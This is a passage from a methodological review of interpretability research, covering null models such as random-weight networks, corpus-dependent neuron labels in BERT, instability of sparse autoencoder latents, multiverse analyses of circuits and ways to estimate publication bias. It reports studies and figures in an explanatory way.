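*The Dead Salmons* separates four problems that researchers often group together:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on chance, such as the choice of texts or a missing correction for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If researchers assume that each direction stands for one concept, for example, they can't properly describe Hewitt's vector, which steers a model towards four tasks at four strengths.
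- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **A mismatch between measurement and claim:** a probe shows that information is readable from the activations, and researchers report that the network computes it.

The random BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with the error, and comparison with random networks can expose much of the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem and illustrates it with a very small system. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. The network still works if researchers switch off just one component, so either A or B can look like the whole circuit, depending on which one they switch off.

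Researchers need a different intervention to tell the two accounts apart, because both already predict the correct output for every input. If they set A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the account based only on B does not predict. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the account based only on A. These tests are easy to choose when researchers know about both pathways, but in a large network they usually don't know which interventions to try.

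### Choosing a null model

A network with random weights is only one possible comparison. Each null model keeps some things and removes others, so beating it supports a different conclusion:

| Null model | What it keeps | What researchers learn if the real result is better |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The probe can't fit arbitrary labels equally well |
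| Random weights | The architecture and the text | Training made a difference |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | What the embeddings hold about single tokens | The later layers learned something too |
| Rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | The individual neurons are special |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network learned early | Later training added something |
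| Random dictionary | The trained network | Training the autoencoder made a difference |

Shuffling labels is a weak test of whether a network has learned a concept. In *To See or To Please* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, probes distinguished activations produced with the full image from those produced without it, with at least 99% accuracy in the best layers. With random labels, accuracy did not exceed 53% in any layer. This shows that the probes could not separate arbitrary groups of activations, but it does not show that training the models created the difference the probes detected.

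*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes probes of a network that designs molecules. The probes passed checks for memorisation, but they did almost as well on every property with an untrained network. For drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with the untrained one. The probes could read these properties from the way the network encodes atoms, without any learned chemistry.

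The relevant test for claims about neurons is to randomly rotate a layer's activations. A linear probe can do just as well after the rotation, but each new "neuron" is a mixture of many old ones. If these mixtures were as easy to describe as the original neurons, Cammarata's case for neurons would be weak. Random directions in BERT have sometimes looked meaningful.

A checkpoint from early in training helps address Rubinov's complaint about null models that leave out familiar facts. It may already reflect word frequencies and common phrases, which makes it a more demanding comparison than a random network.

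The last null model in the table tests the dictionary instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept a trained Gemma model but held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders had an average description score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. Their scores were also close for detecting concepts (0.69 versus 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 versus 0.72).

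However, the near-tie in description scores came from a version whose directions could move up to about 37° from their random starting points. That is a lot of freedom in a layer with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). A direction that moves 37° can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that started at right angles to it. When the team froze the part of the autoencoder that largely determines when each latent is active, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. So the experiment shows that modest learning is enough for a high score, but not that purely random directions do equally well.

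*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) is a good example of how to respond to such a result. The researchers used an autoencoder to detect the effects of fine-tuning on a model. When they replaced its dictionary with random directions, the signal was just as strong, at 16.4 standard deviations from the null compared with 15.9 for the trained dictionary. They kept the finding that fine-tuning changes the activations, but stopped treating it as evidence about the trained latents.

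### Methods that do tell the difference

Some methods find much less in random networks than in trained ones. Shi and colleagues describe a study that used latents from networks trained on chess games to reconstruct the position on the board. The reconstruction scored 0.85 with the trained network and 0.01 with a random one. A single move doesn't reveal the whole position, so token detectors are not enough, and the network has to keep track of the game.

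The reconstruction score could also be misleading. In an early layer where probes found little information about the board, the score was still 0.52 because many pieces were on their starting squares. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded those squares.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for concepts in small groups of a model's raw dimensions, without training an autoencoder. The researchers tested 175 candidates per model in versions of three models with random weights. None reached the threshold in Qwen or Gemma, but 11 did in Mistral. A separate search without named concepts found only one candidate in 600 attempts, which grouped unrelated words such as "widely" and "installed". The researchers used only one set of random weights per model, but the result shows that not every method readily finds concepts in random networks.

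### What this means for published examples

If a random network also gets a high score, the score is weak evidence of learning, but the trained network's latents may still be real. Heap and colleagues make this point, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of autoencoders.

Token detectors may also be genuine in both trained and random networks. A latent that is active on "vegetables" and little else corresponds cleanly to that word even if the weights are random. But a trained network may use this information to predict the next word, while a random network can't use it to do anything sensible. Researchers need to change the latent's activation and observe the output to find out whether the network uses this information.

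Subtracting one score from the other would also be wrong. Suppose 80% of latents have good descriptions in a trained network and 75% do in a random one. More than 5% of the trained latents could still reflect learning, because training may have replaced most of the token detectors with more abstract latents that are equally easy to describe, or harder. The differences in token spread suggest that something like this happens in the later layers.

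The results are most damaging to claims based on average description scores, because a reader can't tell how much of a high average comes from token detectors. They matter less for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures. There is no reason to expect a random network to give a photograph of a bridge and its English name similar activations. Changing the latent also changed what Claude wrote. The results cast more doubt on many of the supposed reasoning latents that Ma and colleagues examined. Those latents responded to words and stock phrases, and a random network would probably also produce latents for words such as "wait" and "let".

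## Do the meanings survive other inputs and other analyses?

A unit that reflects real learning can still have the wrong label. Researchers work out the label from one collection of text and one method of analysis, though other choices would also have been reasonable. If the meaning changes under those other choices, the unit may have seemed to have a clear meaning only because of the text and method the researchers used.

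### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked 164,246 questions from the website Quora by how strongly each one activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. The top questions asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. The researchers then used the same model, with the same weights, to rank sentences from two other sources. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates and reported events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Among about 198,000 sentences from online novels, the top ones described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

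To see whether this was typical, the team added a fourth corpus, a random sample of Wikipedia, and picked 25 neurons and 33 directions at random. Each direction mixes all 768 neurons in the layer. Two annotators looked at each set of ten top-activating sentences and noted any property the sentences shared. For comparison, they did the same with 29 sets of ten random sentences, without knowing which sets were random.

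| How the team chose the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly clearly had more in common than random ones, but what they had in common depended on the corpus. The team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. Random directions did as well as neurons at producing such patterns, so a pattern in the top examples was no evidence that BERT's neurons are special.

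People easily found patterns even in the random sets. Averaged over the two annotators, a person found one in about a third of these sets. Annotators also differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. Across all the sets they judged, one recorded an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another recorded 1.6.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each corpus occupies its own region. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction within a corpus are therefore likely to be neighbours with a shared topic. This doesn't mean that sentences elsewhere become more related to that topic as one moves in the same direction.

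Unusual sentences add to the problem. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, which may help explain why a neuron could seem to be about songs. The most unusual 1% of the questions filled 48% of the top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the team left these questions out.

Activation strength could show that the song-title label is the neuron's real meaning only if one corpus activated the neuron much more strongly than the others. For 38% of the pairs of corpora, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped, so strength gave little reason to prefer either reading.

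Some meanings did survive. The team sorted each corpus into five groups by activation and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of the pairs had the same trend in all four corpora, but about 0.06% would be expected if the trends in different corpora were unrelated.

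The study covers one model, mainly its last layer, and one summary of each sentence. It doesn't show that latents, which researchers usually interpret token by token, are equally unstable.

### Similar texts that leave a latent silent

Neuron 221 responded to more than its label suggested. A latent can also fail to respond to things its label covers, and top-activating examples can't reveal this because they include only texts that activated the latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures by showing a language model 15 texts that activated a latent and asking it to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

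They did not show the model a description of the latent. In early trials, adding an automated description had made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, most tested latents did well. But of the 1,347 with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Chance can't explain this many low scores, because if all 1,347 had a true sensitivity of 0.9, we would expect only about two to score 0.5 or less on ten texts.

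To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people compared 62 of the failed ones with real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real ones as indistinguishable from the latent's other examples.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries with 65,000 latents and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for mathematics may not activate on algebra if the dictionary has a separate latent for algebra. Someone who used the general latent to find mathematical text would then miss some of it.

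These results are encouraging for most latents with high description scores, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the new texts closely imitated the old ones. It could not detect a second meaning in a different kind of text. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude 79% of the latents they sampled from the largest dictionary, because those latents were too rare or stopped responding when the team shortened their examples. The remaining latents were probably more common and simpler than average.

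### A "previous-token" head that often looks elsewhere

Labels for attention heads can also depend on the text. Tigges and colleagues (2024) studied sentences like the one about Mary and John and reported that one head in the small model Pythia-160M was a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested the head on 150 examples from a large collection of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

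This is far more often than chance, since a passage usually contains dozens of earlier tokens. The head does tend to attend to the previous token, but less consistently than the name "previous-token head" suggests.

Haklay and colleagues found the discrepancy while testing an AI agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that designs and runs interpretability experiments. They gave it the components of six published circuits and compared its explanations with those of the original researchers. The agent appeared competitive, but so did a simpler system that read a fixed set of results and ran no experiments.

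Some of the agreement may have come from memory. When the team asked about the Mary-and-John circuit without showing any data, Claude listed specific heads and their published roles. It could also guess roughly how a model tracks which object is in which box. An AI agent's agreement with a famous paper is weak evidence that the paper was right, because the agent may have learned the answer from the paper.

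The agent used the experimental results to some extent rather than relying only on memory. The researchers mixed those results with randomly shuffled versions, and accuracy on the Mary-and-John circuit fell substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture.

The team also found a way to check published groupings of heads without relying on anyone's description of them. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean that heads are more like others in their own group, the published groupings for five circuits scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups therefore captured some real similarity between heads, but their members were not close to interchangeable.

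### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

Even with the same inputs, researchers make many decisions about how to analyse them. Statisticians call these decisions researcher degrees of freedom. They can mislead even a researcher who runs only one analysis, if she chose it after seeing the data and would have chosen another had the data looked different.

Multiverse analysis shows how these decisions affect the results. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes it in four steps: list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and run the rest. Another approach is to give many researchers the same data and let them make the decisions themselves.

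The most famous example comes from brain imaging. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) asked 70 teams to test the same nine hypotheses on the same fMRI data. No two teams used the same workflow. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, the share of teams supporting a hypothesis ranged from about 6% to 84% across the nine hypotheses. For one hypothesis it was 37%, so two teams picked at random would have disagreed about 47% of the time.

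But the teams' underlying results were more alike than their answers. *Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroscientists present images, points out that many of the teams' statistical maps were strongly correlated before anyone applied a threshold. The teams disagreed partly because they reduced similar maps to yes-or-no answers.

The same thing can happen when interpretability researchers decide whether a unit is clean. Suppose two analysts score many units, their scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and each calls the top half clean. Then

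share of units on which they disagree = arccos(ρ)/π

Analysts whose scores correlate at 0.9 will disagree on about 14% of the units. Most of these units will be close to the cut-off, so publishing the scores as well as the verdicts would show that the analysts mostly agree.

It can also be hard to work out which decisions caused a disagreement. In a 2022 study, 73 teams analysed the same question about immigration policy. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that the decisions the organisers identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in the results.

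### AI analysts

Studies with dozens of human teams can take years, but AI agents can repeat the exercise with little effort. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses of three datasets by agents built on four language models. Each agent was given a hypothesis and told exactly which quantity to estimate, then made its own choices about the analysis. A separate AI auditor rejected about a third of the analyses as invalid. In one dataset, on television news and political views, even the analyses that passed differed on the direction of the effect.

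The researchers also changed the instructions. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the wording that most strongly encouraged a search for support than with the most sceptical wording. The auditor reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Just calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect.

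A multiverse can also show that an average is misleading. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, used an AI system to examine brain connections in people with and without schizophrenia. One hypothesis was that the two groups differ more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. Half of the 24 comparisons supported it, but the result depended entirely on the choice of measure. All the comparisons that used two common measures of correlation supported the hypothesis, and none that used two other measures of dependence did.

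### Thousands of analyses of the same circuit

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran a multiverse analysis of GPT-2 Small on the task that asks whether Mary or John received the drink. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to switch components off, which corrupted prompts to use and how to measure success. Every option came from published software, and Mahale fixed the plan before running the main analysis. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

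Mahale summarised each circuit by its size and by whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Two analyses picked at random gave different summaries 73% of the time. If we ignore size, 47.9% of the circuits were mainly in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and 8.5% in middle layers, so

chance that two analyses disagree about the layers = 1 − (0.479² + 0.436² + 0.085²) ≈ 57%

Depending on the analysis, a reader could easily conclude that either early or late layers contribute most.

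Much of this disagreement came from comparing circuits that ranged in size from ten connections to thousands. Between circuits of equal size, the disagreement about layers fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The methods were therefore detecting something, but competent analysts would still often contradict each other.

The measure of success mattered most. Holding it constant reduced the overall disagreement from 73% to 59%, while holding the random choice of prompts constant made almost no difference. But more than half of the 7,561 analyses used the same measure, because the other measures often yielded no circuit. A different mix of measures could give different percentages, and the study covers only one task in one small model.

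### Eighty-five perfect circuits

Better-chosen settings might reduce this disagreement, but they can't remove it if several explanations pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

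There are several ways to compute XOR. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

It could also check separately for each of the two acceptable cases:

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

These formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so a researcher would want to know which one the network uses.

The team found 85 circuits in this network that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to assign logical operations to the neurons that fitted the activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two formulas and searched the network for places that matched the formulas' intermediate steps. Both formulas passed a test in which the researchers changed those steps and checked the output, and together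 they had 159 perfect matches in the network.

The median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. This suggests that richer behaviour may rule out some explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, so researchers have few chances to catch a wrong explanation.

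Méloux and colleagues found a similar problem in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

### The same model, different dictionaries

Researchers using sparse autoencoders may disagree even about which units exist. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of text. They paired each latent from a smaller run with one from a run on 500 million tokens, and counted it as shared if the two closely matched in what activated them and what they added to the reconstruction.

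For one common type of autoencoder, separate training runs shared only 2% of their latents after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. For another type, the figures were 28% and 47%. Yet the autoencoders trained on less text reconstructed the layer almost as well, and often did about as well on other standard tests. Good performance on these tests therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would produce the same latents.

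When a latent was not shared, its best match was sometimes loosely related and sometimes unrelated. For example, the best match for one latent for medical topics was a latent for mathematical expressions and code. In one closely matched pair, both latents responded to comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

The choice of training text also affected how interpretable the latents looked. Training on a deliberately varied set of activations gave higher description scores than training on a random set in 79% of comparisons, but it usually made the reconstruction worse. A researcher could therefore get more latents that look interpretable by training on data that represented the model's ordinary activity less faithfully.

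Ghosh and colleagues also review studies of dictionaries that differ only in their random starting points. Many latents appear in one dictionary but not in another, although each dictionary's latents together cover similar parts of the model's activity. These unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction and tend to fall in the same small regions each time.

### Choices that decide whether a unit is clean

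Four choices are especially likely to change the verdict on a single unit:

| Choice | Lenient option | Strict option | A case where it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation range | The strongest activations | All activations | The Golden Gate Bridge latent, whose weaker activations include other landmarks |
| Corpus | One | Several unrelated ones | BERT's neuron 221 |
| Negative examples | Random texts | Texts that nearly fit the label | The supposed reasoning latents |
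| Breadth of the concept | Anything the examples share | A narrow concept, fixed in advance | The cat-and-car neuron, if it detects a V shape |

A unit's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of negative examples, the texts on which it should be inactive. Suppose a latent labeled "cancer" is active on every text about cancer, 60% of texts about other diseases and nothing else. If the negative examples are random texts, of which 2% are about other diseases, the latent will be wrongly active on only 1.2% of them. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative examples, will be 99.4%. If all the negative examples are about other diseases, its accuracy will be 70%.

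The breadth of a concept is harder to settle because people can nearly always find a broader one. Bolukbasi and colleagues quote nine sentences that activated neuron 221, three from each of three corpora, and every one contains a proper name. Calling it a clean neuron for names would require a test on new sentences with and without names, because that label comes from looking at the nine examples, and many other sentences contain names too.

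With two options for each of the four choices, there are 16 possible analyses of every unit. A unit that is clean in all 16 deserves much more confidence than one that is clean in a single analysis, especially if the researcher tried several and reported the best. The same choices affect any estimate of how common clean units are.

### When a change of meaning is real

A unit may behave systematically even if its meaning varies with context. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions with one meaning everywhere from those with a meaning only within a certain kind of text. The head in Pythia-160M may likewise act reliably as a previous-token head in sentences about Mary and John. If so, the original label was correct for that task but did not specify the inputs it applied to.

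The inputs that activate a unit can also vary more than its effect does, as with the Llama neuron that adds "John" for both software and the Gospels. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied what activated BERT's neurons, so their results don't show whether neuron 221 has a consistent effect.

A similar defence applies to circuits that differ between analyses. Mahale cites Bayat Makou and colleagues, who changed the inputs but not the task and found different circuits that carried out the same computation. In that case, two analysts could name different components and both be right. Mahale tested this possibility and found that the circuits in the multiverse were not interchangeable, so it does not explain why those circuits differed.

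Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If an engineer only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets her do so may be good enough. Such an explanation is less satisfactory if she wants to know what the network actually computes, or how it will behave after untested changes.

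Researchers can check whether a context-dependent meaning is real by stating the context first and then collecting new text. For neuron 221, they could gather questions about music, sport and cookery from a website other than Quora. If questions about songs again ranked highest for the neuron, and ranked highest less often for random directions, the song-title meaning would hold for questions of that kind. If another topic ranked highest for the neuron, the original pattern was probably an accident of the Quora data.

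A meaning that passes this test still supports a more limited claim than "this is the song-title neuron", and the limits matter if people use the label in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire's recent work on neurons, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the company used and suggests trying gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to get around the model's safety training. The post reports no experiments, but someone monitoring a model for misuse would need the labels to hold on inputs like these.

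## Do failed interpretations go unpublished?

A researcher who tests a neuron's label on new text and finds that it doesn't fit can write up the failure or move on to a neuron with a clearer meaning. If most researchers move on, neurons with clear meanings will be overrepresented in the literature. This publication bias is hard to measure because the failures are unpublished, but researchers in medicine and the social sciences have several ways to estimate it.

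### Starting from a complete list

The most direct way to find out whether negative results go unpublished is to take a list of studies made before anyone knew the results and check which ones were published. Medicine has such lists because drug companies must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a drug approved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) used FDA records to follow 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 trials that the FDA judged positive, but only 7 of the 15 that it judged negative. The other eight were either not published or published with a more favourable result.

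In the journals, the drugs beat placebo by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 in the FDA's records. For older antidepressants, journals had accurately reported only 11% of the negative trials and had inflated the average advantage over placebo by about twice as much.

This method depends on the list being complete. It misses studies that nobody registered, and the FDA records in this case covered only drugs that the agency later approved.

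### Deciding before the results

Some journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

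For comparison, most scientists expect no real effects in parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy. *Registered reports*, an analysis of an early use of the format in that field, found that 28.4% of the tests in ordinary papers were statistically significant, compared with 8.4% in registered reports. If there were no real effects, we would expect about 5%, and the figure for registered reports is close enough to be consistent with that.

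Publication bias may not explain the whole gap in psychology. Researchers might choose registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure about, and the result also depends on what one counts. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and found almost identical shares of positive results, at 69% and 68%. Researchers who preregister post their plan in advance, but the journal still sees the results before it decides whether to publish.

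The second figure is so far below 96% partly because van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every test in an ordinary paper, while Scheel and colleagues counted only the first hypothesis and treated partial support as positive. Similarly, an interpretability paper could look like a success from its opening example even if the results are mixed across all the units in its appendix.

### Looking for traces in published results

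Without a list or a comparison group, researchers have to look for signs of bias in the published results themselves. A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its standard error, which measures how imprecise the estimate is. Small, imprecise studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, and large ones should cluster around it. If journals accept only significant results, however, the smallest positive effect they will publish is

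smallest publishable effect ≈ 1.96 × standard error

If only statistically significant results are published, a study with a standard error of 0.1 needs an effect of about 0.2, and one with a standard error of 0.3 needs about 0.6. Small studies with weak effects go unpublished, which leaves the funnel plot lopsided.

A funnel plot can look symmetrical even when studies are missing. Of 74 trials of the older antidepressants, 23 were unpublished. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* found no visible asymmetry in funnel plots of the published trials for any of the 12 drugs. Yet for some drugs, the effect in the full FDA data was about 40% smaller than in the published data.

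A p-curve uses only the significant results, so it doesn't need the missing ones. If there is no real effect, every p-value between 0 and 0.05 is equally likely and the curve is flat. Real effects produce more values close to zero. Researchers who adjust their analysis until it passes the threshold can produce a bump just below 0.05.

Selective reporting doesn't always leave that bump. In *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining*, Bishop and Thompson (2016) simulated researchers who measure several outcomes and report only the significant ones. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The p-curve for such results is flat, so the selection would go unnoticed, though correlated outcomes do skew the curve towards 0.05. Bishop and Thompson also examined p-values that a program had collected from a huge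 number of papers. They found that some were unsuitable because a p-curve requires independent p-values that test each study's main hypothesis.

Selection models estimate how much more likely a significant result is to be published than a null one. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used language models to classify 101,475 political science articles. Among the articles that used statistics, over 90% of abstracts highlighted a significant result and fewer than 2% reported only null results, a ratio of at least 45 to 1.

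To interpret this ratio, we need to know how often studies would find a significant result if there were no selection. Suppose that half of all tested hypotheses are true, that studies detect 80% of the true ones, and that 5% of the tests of false ones are significant by chance. Then 42.5% of studies would find a significant result, and significant results must be about 61 times as likely to appear as null ones to produce a ratio of 45 to 1. If 80% of hypotheses are true and studies detect 90% of them, significant results need to be only about 17 times as likely to appear. Briggs and colleagues' calibration gives a range of roughly 10 to 100. This range includes the effects of both researchers abandoning projects and editors rejecting them, because the data can't separate these causes.

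### What interpretability papers offer

Nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis of interpretability findings, or even a count of positive and negative results in the field. *Reproducibility* (2025) states that AI researchers in general seldom publish negative results, but that is not a measurement of how many are missing. The standard methods would also be hard to apply:

| Method | What it needs | What interpretability offers |
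|---|---|---|
| Following registered studies | A list of studies drawn up before the results | No such registry, though some teams score every unit in a layer or dictionary |
| Registered reports | Many papers that journals accepted before the results | Few registered studies of any kind |
| Funnel plot | Effects on one scale, with standard errors | Several incompatible scores, often without standard errors |
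| P-curve | An independent p-value for each study's main claim | Mostly examples and scores |
| Selection model | The success rate before selection, or enough data to estimate it | No agreed estimate |

Averaging scores across studies would be meaningless because the studies use different measures. A description score of 0.5 would be very good on Bills and colleagues' correlation measure, but no better than guessing on the ranking measure that Heap and colleagues used. Circuit researchers often report faithfulness, the share of the network's behaviour that a circuit reproduces by itself, which can be negative if the circuit pushes the network towards the wrong answer.

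Even if every paper reported a p-value, p-curves would have a problem, because interpretability researchers can use so much text that very weak effects become statistically significant. With 10,000 texts, a correlation of just 0.05 between a latent and a concept has a p-value below one in a million. The curve would suggest that the field's effects are real, and they might be, but it wouldn't show that they are large enough for the latents to count as clean.

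A selection model requires a value for how often interpretation succeeds before anyone selects the results. For claims about clean units, that rate is the prevalence researchers are trying to measure, so assuming a value would assume the answer.

Complete sets of scores offer the best opportunity to check whether failed interpretations go unpublished. One example is Choi and colleagues' set for the Llama model they studied, which includes the failures regardless of which neurons anyone later writes about.

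### A study that researchers could run

Researchers could start by collecting all the interpretability papers from a few conferences and workshops, along with preprints and forum posts, where many of the field's results appear. For each one, they would record the headline measure, the number of units it covers, how many candidates the team searched and how they chose among them.

Language models could do most of the reading. Briggs and colleagues first tested their models against answers that experts had agreed on, and measured their overall accuracy and how often they missed each type of result. Conference checklists could also help. The checklist attached to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders, includes a question on whether a paper reports error bars or significance tests for its main claims, and what kind of variation they capture. Authors fill in these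 checklists themselves, so somebody would need to verify a sample.

The next step would be to plot the headline score against the number of units, with a separate plot for each kind of score. Suppose that description scores average 0.60 across a network's units, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and that researchers write up a small study only if its average is at least 0.70. About 16% of studies of four randomly chosen units will reach that threshold, and their scores will average 0.75. A study of 100 units will almost never reach it, but a team that scores thousands may publish whatever it finds because the dataset is useful in itself. The plot would then show small studies averaging about 0.75 and very large ones about 0.60.

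The same pattern could have an innocent cause. A team that spends months on four units will sensibly choose ones that look interesting, and may say so, as Templeton and colleagues did. Small and large studies may also use different networks, so it would be better to compare units from the same network. Suppose papers have illustrated 200 latents from one public dictionary. Researchers could score every latent in that dictionary the same way and see where the 200 rank. If the illustrated latents are typical, their average percentile will be about 50, with a standard error of 2. An average of 80 would mean readers have been seeing unusually clean latents.

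This would measure the combined effect of all the choices that determine which results reach readers. It couldn't show how much of the effect came from publication, because a researcher may have picked a latent for its clarity before she had anything to publish. To separate the two, someone would have to examine researchers' unpublished results.

### Opening the file drawer

Since 2011, neuroscientists at the University of Liverpool have used electrodes on the scalp to measure a brain response to symmetrical patterns. When the pandemic stopped their experiments in 2020, they collected the data from all 40 of their projects, only 17 of which they had published. They made all the data public and compared the published projects with the unpublished ones in *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (Makin, Tyson-Carr et al., 2022).

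The catalogue contains 249 average responses, 115 from published work and 134 from unpublished work. The published responses averaged 1.14 microvolts, the unpublished ones 0.80, and all of them together 0.95. Someone who had read only the published papers would have overestimated the response by about 19%. The published experiments were also smaller, averaging 23 participants compared with 29 in the unpublished ones.

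The funnel plot of the published responses was lopsided, which researchers usually take as a sign of publication bias. But the plot was still lopsided after the team added all the unpublished responses, so missing studies could not be the cause. Funnel plots can therefore wrongly suggest publication bias, and the antidepressant trials show that they can also fail to detect it.

Makin and colleagues don't think publication bias is a problem in their research, because the published and unpublished experiments used different images and tasks, so their averages could differ anyway. They also compared two other brain responses from the same recordings, whose size should not have affected whether a paper appeared. One was almost identical in published and unpublished work, but the other was 22% larger in published work, even though nobody had a reason to select for it. A difference between the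 two groups is therefore not enough to show selection. But the catalogue did settle the most important question, whether the response to symmetry exists, because the response was still far from zero when the team included every experiment.

An interpretability team could build a similar catalogue of every circuit it looked for and every latent it tried to explain. It could rerun the abandoned attempts with the same model, texts and score as the published ones, which would avoid some of Makin and colleagues' difficulty and be much easier than bringing volunteers back to a laboratory. The team would still have to include the attempts it gave up after an hour, since these are the easiest to forget.

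AI agents make such records easier to keep, because their plans, code and logs can be saved automatically. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that researchers left failures unpublished partly because finding an old failure was harder than repeating it. Language models can now search and summarise large collections of failed experiments, which makes publishing them more worthwhile.

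### Thirty projects, with the code run again

Papers can also hide failures that are visible in their code and data. In February 2026, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined 30 interpretability projects by running the code as well as reading the reports. AI agents had produced 20 of the projects. Ten of these were attempts to replicate established findings, such as the Mary-and-John circuit, and ten investigated open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The remaining ten projects were published work by human researchers.

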